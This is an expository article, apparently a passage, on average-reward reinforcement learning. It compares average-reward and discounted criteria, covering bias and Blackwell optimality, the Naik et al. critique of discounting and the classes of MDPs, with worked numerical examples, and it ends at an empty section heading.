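# Average-reward reinforcement learning in communicating Markov decision processes

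## What does it mean to maximise average reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. When the agent acts, its environment changes and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the immediate result. Most researchers add up these rewards with weights that shrink over time, so that later rewards count for less. In average-reward reinforcement learning, the agent acts without end and tries to earn as much reward per step as it can, on average, so a reward a million steps away counts as much as one now.

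Ronald Howard studied the average-reward criterion in 1960, before reinforcement learning was a field, for systems whose workings are fully known. Schwartz (1993) applied it to learning agents in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, which introduced R-learning, an algorithm modelled on Q-learning. Mahadevan (1996) tested R-learning extensively in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* and found that it was quite sensitive to how the agent explores, but could outperform Q-learning when tuned.

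### Tasks that never end

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and an expected reward $r(s,a)$ for taking that action in state $s$. The word "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

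A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can depend on the whole history or the current time step, and it can choose at random. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it chooses in the same way each time the agent returns to that state.

Some tasks come in episodes, while continuing tasks go on without end or resets. *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward* (Naik, 2024) gives chess as the typical episodic task, since every game starts afresh and a bad move can spoil only the game in which it occurs. Its example of a continuing task is a Mars rover that hits a rock, damages a sensor, and has to use the damaged sensor on every later outing. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives more everyday examples of continuing tasks, including routing internet packets, managing warehouse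 inventory and controlling the temperature in a data centre.

*Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) includes a test problem in which customers queue for ten servers. Each customer has a priority of 1, 2, 4 or 8, which is also the reward for serving that customer. At every step, the agent either assigns the customer at the head of the queue to a free server, if there is one, or turns the customer away for a reward of 0. The state consists of that customer's priority and the number of free servers. Turning away a customer worth 1 can increase the average reward because it keeps a server free for a customer worth 8. Accepting everyone whenever a server is free earns about 2.2 per step, while the best policy earns close to 2.7. The queue never ends, so reward per step is the obvious way to compare the two policies.

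### Adding up an endless stream

Let $R_1, R_2, \dots$ be the rewards an agent receives when it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The simplest score is the expected total:

$$V^{\text{total}}_\pi(s) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right].$$

Comparing policies by total reward works if the rewards are sure to stop after some finite time, as Schwartz (1993) points out in *Thinking Locally to Act Globally*, but in general they do not. Both queue policies have an infinite total, so we cannot use it to rank the policy with an average reward of 2.7 above the one with 2.2.

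Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace two ways around the problem. One, which David Blackwell took up in 1962 after earlier work by Richard Bellman, is to multiply each reward by a power of a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

$$V^{\gamma}_\pi(s) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,t-1} R_t \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right].$$

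A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is finite, though the ranking of policies can now change with $\gamma$. Howard's way was to divide the total by the number of steps. For a policy of any kind, the result is the reward rate:

$$\bar r_\pi(s) = \liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[R_t \mid S_0 = s\right].$$

Many papers call this quantity the gain.

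The "lim inf" is a lower limit, roughly the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning, however long one waits. The definition uses it because the running average may never settle. This can happen even in an MDP with a single state and two actions, as in *Examples Concerning Abelian and Cesaro Limits* (2013). Suppose the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, and the policy switches between them in blocks of doubling length: one step of the first action, two of the second, four of the first, and so on. After each of the first five blocks, the running average is 1, 1/3, 5/7, 1/3 and 21/31. It returns to exactly 1/3 after every even number of blocks and climbs back to about 2/3 after every odd number. The running average therefore has no ordinary limit, and a definition that relied on one would leave this policy without a score, whereas the lower limit gives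 it a conservative score of 1/3.

The switching policy's running average fails to converge because the policy's choices depend on the time step. For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, the running average always converges, so an ordinary limit is enough. Considering only stationary policies also doesn't lower the best achievable average reward. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) restates the classical result that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, with an average reward at least as high as even the *upper* limit of any other policy's running average. In the one-state example, always taking the rewarding action gives an average of 1, which is higher than the upper limit of the switching policy's running average.

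### Where a policy spends its time

Under a fixed stationary policy, the decision process becomes a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities $P_\pi(s,s')$ of moving from one to another. Each state is either transient or recurrent. The agent visits a transient state only finitely often. For example, a factory machine passes through the state "brand new" once. The recurrent states form recurrent classes, which are sets of states that the agent never leaves once it enters. Within a class, it keeps revisiting every state. A finite chain has at least one recurrent class.

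Suppose for now that it has exactly one. Then there is a single set of long-run shares of time, $d_\pi(s)$, one for each state. This is the stationary distribution, and it satisfies

$$d_\pi(s') = \sum_{s} d_\pi(s)\, P_\pi(s,s') \quad \text{for every } s', \qquad \sum_s d_\pi(s) = 1.$$

In words, the flow into each state balances the flow out of it. Transient states have a share of zero. The reward rate is the expected one-step reward $r_\pi(s)$ weighted by these shares:

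$$\bar r_\pi = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s).$$

$d_\pi(s)$ is the long-run share of time the agent spends in state $s$. When the chain is periodic, this can differ from the probability of finding the agent in $s$ at a very late step. If a machine runs on every even step and stands still on every odd one, the probability of finding it running alternates between 1 and 0, but it runs half the time. *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) explains that the average of these probabilities over time converges in every finite MDP, while the probabilities themselves are guaranteed to converge only if the chain is aperiodic. With a clock-driven policy, even the time shares can fail to exist, for the same reason as in the block-switching example.

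If a policy has several recurrent classes, its reward rate can depend on where the agent starts. Naik draws an MDP with two separate loops, where the same policy earns 1 per step forever if it starts in the left loop and −1 if it starts in the right. Naik rules this out by assuming that the policy has a single recurrent class, which makes its rate the same from every starting state. An environment is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. This makes the best achievable rate the same from every starting state, but a particular policy's rate can still vary, so assuming only that the environment is communicating would not be enough.

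### Being ahead or behind

Two starting states can share a reward rate without being equally good places to start. The differential value measures the difference. It is the expected sum of everything the agent earns above or below its own reward rate:

$$v_\pi(s) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(R_t - \bar r_\pi\right) \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right].$$

Differential value is also called bias or relative value. Subtracting the average reward from each reward keeps the sum from growing without bound. In a periodic chain the sum can still oscillate, so Naik's general definition takes the long-run average of the partial sums.

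Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues picture the expected total reward as a curve plotted against the number of steps $n$. After a while the curve follows the straight line $n\,\bar r_\pi + v_\pi(s)$. Its slope is the reward rate $\bar r_\pi$, which is the same from every starting state, and its intercept is the differential value $v_\pi(s)$.

Splitting off the first step of the sum gives the equation that links the two quantities, the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

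$$v_\pi(s) = r_\pi(s) - \bar r_\pi + \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\, v_\pi(s').$$

There is one such equation per state, but the reward rate is also unknown, so there is one more unknown than there are equations. The equations still determine the reward rate, but they determine the differential values only up to a constant, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every equation true. To choose among the solutions, one can set the value of a reference state to zero, or require the values to average to zero when weighted by $d_\pi$, as the true differential values do.

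### A machine that breaks down

A machine under a fixed maintenance policy is either running or broken. In each step, a running machine earns a reward of 1 and then breaks with probability 0.1. A broken machine earns 0, and the repair crew fixes it with probability 0.5.

The flow between the two states has to balance, so $0.1\, d(\text{running}) = 0.5\, d(\text{broken})$. The machine therefore spends five times as long running as broken, or 5/6 of the time running and 1/6 broken. Counting steps gives the same answer, because a run lasts ten steps on average and a repair lasts two, so the machine runs for an average of ten steps in every twelve. The reward rate is $\tfrac56 \cdot 1 + \tfrac16 \cdot 0 = \tfrac56$.

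The Bellman equations are

$$v(\text{running}) = 1 - \tfrac56 + 0.9\, v(\text{running}) + 0.1\, v(\text{broken}),$$

$$v(\text{broken}) = 0 - \tfrac56 + 0.5\, v(\text{running}) + 0.5\, v(\text{broken}).$$

The first equation rearranges to $0.1\,[v(\text{running}) - v(\text{broken})] = \tfrac16$, so the two values differ by 5/3. The second equation gives the same difference. If we set the weighted average of the values to zero, they are 5/18 for running and −25/18 for broken.

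The 5/3 is a head start. Compare two identical machines, one running and one broken at the outset, and add up what each can expect to produce:

| Steps | Starts running | Starts broken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 2.76 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 8.61 | 6.94 | 1.67 |
| 60 | 50.28 | 48.61 | 1.67 |

The gap grows by 1, then 0.4, then 0.16, with each increase 0.4 times the last, and levels off at 5/3. After that the two machines produce at the same pace, so the one that started broken never catches up. An owner who cares about total output should be willing to give up as much as 5/3 units of it for an instant repair.

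We can get the same number more quickly. A broken machine takes two steps on average to start running, and from then on it does as well as a machine that was running from the start, but two steps behind. Two steps at 5/6 each come to 5/3. Schwartz explains the general idea: subtracting the average from every reward measures each step against what the agent normally earns in that time. If the average is positive, a step with zero reward therefore counts as a loss.

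### A million wasted steps

Now suppose the owner leaves the machine switched off for the first million steps and then runs it as before. This loses about 833,333 units of output. The running average is about 0.75 after ten million steps and about 0.8325 after a billion. In the limit it is 5/6, the same as without the delay, so the two policies tie under the average-reward criterion. Any finite loss, however large, leaves the limit unchanged, because the loss divided by $n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows.

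How much a slow start matters depends on how long the machine actually runs. It is negligible over billions of steps, but if the machine is scrapped after ten million, it will have produced a tenth less than it could have.

Policies that tie can also differ in ways that matter. Suppose an agent has to reach a goal, receives a negative reward for each step on the way, and then stays at the goal with zero reward. Every policy that reaches the goal has a reward rate of zero, however long its route.

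The usual remedy is to break ties with the differential value. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe this stricter standard, called bias optimality, which selects the policy with the most extra reward at the beginning from among those that maximise the long-run average. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines a policy as bias-optimal if its shortfall from the best possible discounted value vanishes in every state as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The owner who wastes a million steps fails that test because the shortfall approaches 833,333 instead of zero.

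Meeting the stricter standard can improve results in practice. Mahadevan (1996), in *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies*, found that bias-optimal policies for a queue with admission control used the queue much more efficiently than policies from a method that optimised only average reward. But bias-optimal policies are harder to compute, because finding them requires solving at least two nested optimality equations. Most average-reward algorithms optimise only average reward.

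## Why not simply discount future rewards?

Discounting can distinguish between policies that the average-reward criterion ranks equally. Leaving a machine switched off for its first million steps doesn't change its long-run average reward, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it eliminates practically all of the discounted return. Discounted problems are also easier to solve. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) points out that standard methods solve them whatever the structure of the MDP, while nearly all recent methods for average reward need strong assumptions. Giving up discounting therefore needs justification. Naik and colleagues make the best-known argument for doing so in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, and they mean the title literally.

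### Comparing policies state by state

An optimisation problem, in their definition, consists of a set of candidates and a function that gives each candidate a number. In an episodic task, the candidates are policies and the number is the expected total reward per episode. In a continuing task with discounting, the usual definition of an optimal policy looks different. A policy $\pi^*$ is optimal if

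$$V^{\gamma}_{\pi^*}(s) \ge V^{\gamma}_{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi.$$

This definition compares two policies state by state. If one is better from state A and the other is better from state B, neither ranks above the other, so the ranking is only a partial order.

The disagreement does no harm if the agent can choose its action separately in each state, because some policy is then best from every state, as Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus proved in 1959. But many problems have far too many states for a table with one entry each. The agent then relies on function approximation, computing its action probabilities from a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. The formula can represent only some policies, and these usually don't include one that is best from every state. Among the policies it can represent, there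 may be none that does at least as well as the others from every state.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose an agent lives in two rooms. Staying put pays 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2, and moving to the other room pays 0. The agent can't tell the rooms apart, so its policy has a single parameter $p$, the probability of staying. With a discount factor of 0.9, its policies have these values:

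| Probability of staying | Value from room 1 | Value from room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.81 | 3.13 | 4.97 |
| 0.90 | 2.89 | 6.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.76 | 9.14 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

An agent that starts in room 1 must have some chance of leaving, but it will then sometimes leave room 2 as well, so it does best to stay with a probability of about 0.81. An agent that starts in room 2 should never move. The policy with $p = 0.5$ is worse than the one with 0.81 from both rooms, so we can discard it. From 0.81 upwards, increasing $p$ raises the return from room 2 but lowers it from room 1, so the definition above doesn't rank these policies.

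The last premise is that this setting matters. Naik and colleagues argue that it is the one that matters for AI, because the world is too large to represent in tables and an agent with a single lifetime can't reset it. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, restate the argument for industrial process control and autonomous monitoring. The premise is easy to accept for tasks like these, but it has less force for an agent that trains in a simulator, where somebody can restart the task.

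### Weighting states by how often the agent visits them

The obvious fix is to combine the values of all states into one number, $\sum_s \mu(s) V^\gamma_\pi(s)$, using weights $\mu$. For an agent that never stops, a natural choice of weights is the share of time it spends in each state, $d_\pi(s)$. But with these weights, the discount factor has no effect on how policies are ranked.

To see why, start from the Bellman equation for discounted values, $V^\gamma_\pi(s) = r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s') V^\gamma_\pi(s')$. Multiply both sides by $d_\pi(s)$ and add up over the states:

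$$\sum_s d_\pi(s) V^\gamma_\pi(s) = \sum_s d_\pi(s) r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Big[\sum_s d_\pi(s) P_\pi(s,s')\Big] V^\gamma_\pi(s').$$

The first sum on the right is the reward rate $\bar r_\pi$. The bracket is the flow into state $s'$, which equals $d_\pi(s')$ because the flows balance. The weighted average of the values therefore appears on both sides, and collecting it on the left gives

$$(1-\gamma) \sum_s d_\pi(s) V^\gamma_\pi(s) = \bar r_\pi.$$

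This holds in the two-room example. An agent that stays with probability 0.9 spends half its time in each room, so its average discounted value is $(2.89 + 6.11)/2 = 4.5$. Multiplying by one minus the discount factor, $1 - 0.9$, gives 0.45. This equals its average reward per step, because the agent is in room 2 half the time and earns a reward of 1 on 90% of its steps there.

If we start watching an agent long after it has settled into its routine, we expect it to earn $\bar r_\pi$ on every step. Discounting multiplies these equal amounts by weights that sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, so it doesn't change how policies rank. Naik and colleagues note that the same is true of any other weights over time that have a finite sum. Hyperbolic discounting is an exception because its weights shrink too slowly to have one.

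When states are weighted this way, choosing between $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ changes only how the objective is written.

### One reward now or two later

Not every discounted algorithm maximises the reward rate, as Naik and colleagues show with a "two-choice" MDP. Common algorithms such as Q-learning and Sarsa estimate the discounted value of each action and mostly pick the action with the highest value in the current state. In the example, the agent has a real choice only in state 0, where going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and going right gives a reward of 2 after five steps.

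Suppose that both choices lead around a loop of five steps and back to state 0, and that the 2 arrives on the fifth step. Then always going left earns 1/5 per step and always going right earns 2/5. The discounted values from state 0 are

$$V^\gamma_{\text{left}}(0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^5}, \qquad V^\gamma_{\text{right}}(0) = \frac{2\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^5}.$$

Going right has the higher discounted value only if $2\gamma^4 > 1$, that is, if $\gamma$ exceeds $2^{-1/4}$, or about 0.841. At $\gamma = 0.8$, going left is worth 1.49 and going right 1.22, so the agent goes left and earns half the reward rate it could. At $\gamma = 0.9$, going right is worth 3.20 and going left 2.44, so the agent goes right.

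The agent chooses the wrong direction at $\gamma = 0.8$ even though the averaging identity still holds. Averaged over the states of its own loop, the left-going policy has a value of 1 and the right-going policy a value of 2, which is the correct ranking. The right-going average includes the high values of the states just before the reward of 2, but an agent at the fork compares only what follows from state 0. For an algorithm that chooses actions this way, changing the discount factor can change the resulting policy.

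Discounting can keep an agent from finishing a task. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and a goal at one end, where a solution that minimises discounted cost can miss a goal that the agent is able to reach. A careful choice of discount factor could prevent this, but the paper treats discounting as a heuristic and names average cost per step as an alternative.

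### Turning the discount factor up

In the two-choice example, a discount factor of 0.8 is too low, but 0.99 is high enough. But if the loops take 100 steps instead of five, with the reward of 2 still arriving on the last step, the threshold rises to 0.993, and with 1,000 steps it rises to 0.9993. The threshold also rises when the rewards are closer together. If going right gives a reward of 1.01 instead of 2, the threshold for the five-step loops is 0.9975, although the wrong choice then reduces the reward rate by only about 1%.

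In any particular finite MDP, some discount factor below 1 is high enough. Blackwell proved in 1962 that some policy, now called a Blackwell-optimal policy, is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik go through the proof, which starts from the fact that a fixed stationary policy's discounted values solve a system of linear equations. Each value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, and so is the difference between two policies' values. Unless this difference is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many discount factors. Since a finite MDP has finitely many states and deterministic stationary policies, the rankings of these policies stop changing above some discount factor below 1. Above that point, a policy that is optimal at one discount factor is optimal at all higher ones.

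A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best reward rate. The reverse doesn't hold, since a policy that wastes its first million steps can still have the best reward rate. Anyone who uses discounting needs to know the discount factor above which *every* discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik call this the Blackwell discount factor and prove that it exists in every finite MDP. In the two-choice example, it is 0.841.

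We could work that out because we knew the loops and the rewards. A learning agent doesn't know them, so the best it can hope for is a safe value based on coarse facts about the environment. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, proved the strongest bounds so far. Suppose there are $n$ states, the rewards are whole numbers between $-W$ and $W$, and all transition probabilities are fractions with the common denominator $M$. Then the Blackwell discount factor $\gamma_B$ satisfies

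$$\frac{\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B} \;\le\; 4\,W M^{n-1} \binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor}.$$

The two-choice example has nine states, rewards of at most 2 and no randomness ($M = 1$). The right-hand side is 2,016, so any discount factor above 0.9995 is certain to be safe, although the true threshold is much lower, at 0.841. With ten states, rewards between −1 and 1, and probabilities in tenths, the right-hand side is about 1.8 trillion. This is still a great improvement on the general bound that Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) had proved a year earlier in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, which comes to about $9 \times 10^{28}$ in the same case.

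A better proof cannot, in general, bring these numbers down to something practical, because the factor $M^{n-1}$ in the bound is unavoidable. Allamigeon and colleagues constructed an MDP in which the agent can stay where it is for zero reward, or take a negative reward for a 1 in $M^{n-1}$ chance of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The gamble is worthwhile only for an agent that looks ahead at least about $M^{n-1}$ steps.

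The lottery isn't a communicating environment, because the agent never leaves the winning state. But communicating environments can be difficult too, even without randomness. In another of their constructions, the agent either stays put for a reward of 0 or goes around a loop with a fixed sequence of rewards. The Blackwell discount factor is then the largest root below 1 of the polynomial that has those rewards as its coefficients. For example, a loop with rewards −1, 0, 0, 0 and 2 gives $-1 + 2\gamma^4$, whose root is again 0.841. For some sequences of whole-number rewards, the root is extremely close to 1, and the number of steps the agent has to look ahead can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of states, even when the size of the rewards is bounded.

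Setting $\gamma$ close enough to 1 to be safe takes more computation and data. Gaubert and colleagues note that the work of solving a known discounted problem grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the usual iterative methods, and that the data needed to learn an unknown one grow with the cube of that quantity. In the two-choice example, using the guaranteed 0.9995 instead of the true threshold would multiply the cubic term by about 30 million. The approach is more practical when the model is fully known, and Grand-Clément and Petrik use it to obtain polynomial-time algorithms for average-optimal policies. An agent that only needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward rate can also discount much more heavily, with $1-\gamma$ of about $\varepsilon$ divided by the travel time between the hardest-to-connect states.

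A discount factor near 1 also causes trouble during learning. Naik and colleagues report that most algorithms become increasingly unstable as the factor approaches 1. Kazemi and colleagues add that a neural network may lack the resolution to tell a good action from a slightly worse one. In the two-choice example with $\gamma = 0.99$, going right in state 0 is worth 39.2, and going left once before returning to the best policy is worth 38.3. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the values are 399.2 and 398.2. The difference stays near 1 while the values grow tenfold, so at $\gamma = 0.999$ an error of 1% is enough to hide it. Most of each value is the reward rate divided by $1-\gamma$. This term is the same for both actions, and reward centering removes it.

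### When is discounted reward the right objective?

Naik and colleagues' title claims more than their argument establishes. For any fixed weights $\mu$ over starting states, $\sum_s \mu(s) V^\gamma_\pi(s)$ gives every policy a number, so maximising it is an optimisation problem by their own definition. In the two rooms, an agent that always starts in room 1 with $\gamma = 0.9$ should unambiguously stay with probability 0.81.

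They consider this reply, but object that such weights give too much importance to the beginning of the agent's life, since a continuing agent may never see its starting states again. They accept that other fixed weights could be useful in some applications, but regard them as an extension of the usual problem because someone has to give the agent the weights. This is a reasonable judgement about which objective suits a continuing task, but it is weaker than the claim that discounting has no objective.

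*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defends discounted return from a fixed distribution of starting states. It calls this objective arguably more natural when the aim is to have one good policy at the end of training, as it says is the case in most practical applications. But it adds that the agent must be able to return to the starting states during training, unless one makes strong assumptions about the environment. A continuing task has no such resets, so the defence applies mainly to agents that train in one setting and work in another.

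Discounting also has a literal meaning in some tasks. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, describes it as random termination. If a task has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending after each step, it reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^{t-1}$, so the discounted sum is the expected total reward. Such a task lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. If a machine has a 1% chance of being scrapped after each step, its owner should therefore use a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a much stronger reason to repair it quickly than the average-reward criterion does. In finance, interest rates can also give discounting a literal meaning.

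Many people who use discounting have no such reason. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) observes that most state-of-the-art algorithms optimise discounted reward, while their designers measure performance by total or average reward. It calls the discounted objective a "crutch" in such cases. If researchers don't judge the finished agent by its discounted reward, it is hard to argue that they wanted to maximise discounted reward in the first place.

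### Discounting when data are scarce

A crutch can still be useful. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied an agent that estimates the transition probabilities from $n$ samples of each state-action pair and then plans as though its estimates were exact. They judged the resulting policy by its value at a fixed discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but let the agent plan with a lower one, $\gamma$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and the agent knows them, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it loses at most

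$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

compared with the best policy, from any state. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The part before the plus sign is the price of impatience, which shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ rises to $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The part after it is the price of a faulty model, and grows with $\gamma$.

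The number of policies that could be optimal under *some* set of transition probabilities, $|\Pi_\gamma|$, never falls as $\gamma$ rises. At $\gamma = 0$ there is only one such policy, barring ties, because the agent just takes the highest immediate reward. Near $\gamma = 1$, almost every policy is included. Planning with a larger $\gamma$ therefore makes it easier to overfit noise in the samples. In simulations on random MDPs, with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, the loss first fell and then rose as $\gamma$ increased. The best $\gamma$ increased as the number of samples per state-action pair grew from 2 to 20.

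Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found out what a low discount factor does inside temporal-difference learning. This method learns the value of a state by nudging its estimate $V(s)$ towards the reward $r$ plus the discounted estimate for the next state, $V(s')$. The nudge is proportional to $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which we can rewrite in terms of a higher discount factor $\gamma_e$:

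$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}\left[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}\, r + \gamma_e V(s') - V(s) - \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma} V(s)\right].$$

Apart from some rescaling, the bracket is the usual update for $\gamma_e$ with an extra term that pulls $V(s)$ towards zero. Statisticians call this regularisation and use it to avoid fitting noise. With $\gamma_e = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the pull is a tenth of the current estimate.

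Discounting works as a regulariser, but on small grid worlds Amit and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters helped about as much. Lowering the discount factor helped most when data were scarce, when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly from one part of the environment to another.

More recently, Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, studied which environments favour a short horizon. They measured losses at the Blackwell discount factor and derived a bound that depends on how much the agent's actions affect the next state. If actions have no effect on the next state, an agent that considers only the next reward loses nothing. Their analysis also suggests that short horizons may suit agents that can't fully observe the state, though they acknowledge that this part of the bound is often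 loose.

Shortening the horizon may help even when data is plentiful. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested methods that learn from a fixed dataset, using up to a billion data points. It found that many standard methods stopped improving on long tasks however much data they had, and that shortening the horizon let them improve again. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a shortened horizon can make it impossible to identify the optimal policy. Both papers study shortening the horizon in general, so their findings apply to the discount factor only by analogy.

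These results support using a low discount factor as a setting of the learning algorithm, which Naik and colleagues never ruled out. Jiang and colleagues still need a separate, higher discount factor to define a good result.

### Does average reward always pick a winner?

Naik and colleagues conclude that with average reward, unlike with discounting, there is always a best policy among those the agent can represent. They reason that an objective that gives every policy a number puts all policies in order. But the two-room example shows that such an ordering doesn't guarantee a best policy.

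If the agent stays with any probability $p$ below 1, it spends half its time in each room and earns $p/2$ per step, wherever it starts. If $p$ is exactly 1, it never leaves the room it starts in, and earns 0 per step in room 1 or 1 per step in room 2. An agent that starts in room 1 therefore earns 0.45 per step when $p$ is 0.9, 0.495 when it is 0.99 and 0.4995 when it is 0.999, but nothing when it is 1. For every policy there is a better one, so none is best. The environment is communicating, since the agent can always get to the other room in one move.

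One mistake in the argument is to assume that an ordered set must have a largest member. The numbers below 1/2 are ordered, but none of them is the largest. A policy also need not have a single reward rate, because the rate can depend on the starting state. Never moving is the best policy from room 2 and ties for the worst from room 1, which is the kind of disagreement between states that Naik and colleagues object to in discounting. They assume "mild conditions" under which the starting state makes no difference in the long run, but the policy with $p = 1$ violates them.

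A best representable policy is guaranteed to exist if every representable policy has a single recurrent class, the action probabilities vary continuously with the parameters, and the set of allowed parameters is bounded and includes its boundary. The reward rate then also varies continuously with the parameters, so it reaches a maximum. We could meet these conditions by forcing the agent to move at least 1% of the time. The best policy would then be $p = 0.99$, but that value follows from our arbitrary choice of 1%.

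A discounted objective with a fixed starting room does better here. From room 1, the best probability of staying, $p$, is 0.81 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.93 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and these policies earn 0.41 and 0.47 per step. There is still no Blackwell-optimal choice, because the best $p$ keeps increasing towards 1 as $\gamma$ does. Blackwell's proof relied on there being finitely many policies to compare, and here there are infinitely many. Grand-Clément and Petrik attribute the underlying difficulty to the fact that the reward rate can jump when the policy changes only slightly. These jumps also cause trouble for methods that improve a policy in small steps.

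All of this happens because the agent must behave the same way in both rooms. If it could tell them apart, it would leave room 1, stay in room 2 and earn 1 per step, whichever room it started in.

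## When is there one best average, whatever the starting state?

Suppose the agent can tell the two rooms apart, and staying now gives a reward of 1 in either room while moving gives 0. In this "stay-or-move" example, the best reward rate is 1 from both rooms. One of the best policies is "always stay", which has two recurrent classes, one for each room. Many theorems about average reward assume that no policy has more than one recurrent class, so they don't cover even this simple environment.

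### Five kinds of environment

Researchers classify environments by where the agent can go, ignoring the rewards. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, use four classes, and communicating environments make a fifth:

- **Ergodic**: under every stationary policy, the agent keeps returning to every state, and its visits don't follow a fixed cycle.
- **Unichain**: every stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class, possibly with some transient states.
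- **Communicating**: for any two states, some policy has a positive probability of taking the agent from the first to the second.
- **Weakly communicating**: the agent can get from any state to any other within one group of states, no action leads out of the group, and all other states are transient under every policy.
- **Multichain**: the general case, in which the best reward rate may depend on the starting state.

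Every MDP is multichain, because the term places no restriction on the environment. Some authors use the word more narrowly. For example, Feinberg and Yang, in *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP multichain only if it isn't unichain.

Wan and colleagues credit the idea of a communicating MDP to Bather and that of a weakly communicating MDP to Platzman. In *Optimal decision procedures for finite Markov chains. Part II* (1973), Bather allowed the controller to choose from a continuum of transition probabilities in each state and proved that an optimal policy exists if the system is communicating. Platzman called what is now the weakly communicating case "simply connected" in *Improved Conditions for Convergence in Undiscounted Markov Renewal Programming* (1977).

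Small changes to the two rooms produce every combination of these properties:

| Version of the two rooms | Ergodic | Unichain | Communicating | Weakly communicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action has a 10% chance of doing the opposite | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent can't stay in room 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Original stay-or-move | no | no | yes | yes |
| The agent can't stay in room 1 or leave room 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
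| Original, plus a lobby that the agent leaves for good | no | no | no | yes |
| The agent can't leave room 2 | no | no | no | no |

Every ergodic environment is both unichain and communicating, and every environment with either of those properties is weakly communicating. But neither property implies the other. The original rooms are communicating but not unichain. If the agent has to leave room 1 and can't leave room 2, the environment is unichain but not communicating.

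Every unichain environment is weakly communicating. If an environment isn't weakly communicating, it has two separate groups of states, and the agent can stay in either one forever. A policy that stays in whichever group it starts in has at least two recurrent classes, so the environment isn't unichain.

### Why the best rate is the same everywhere

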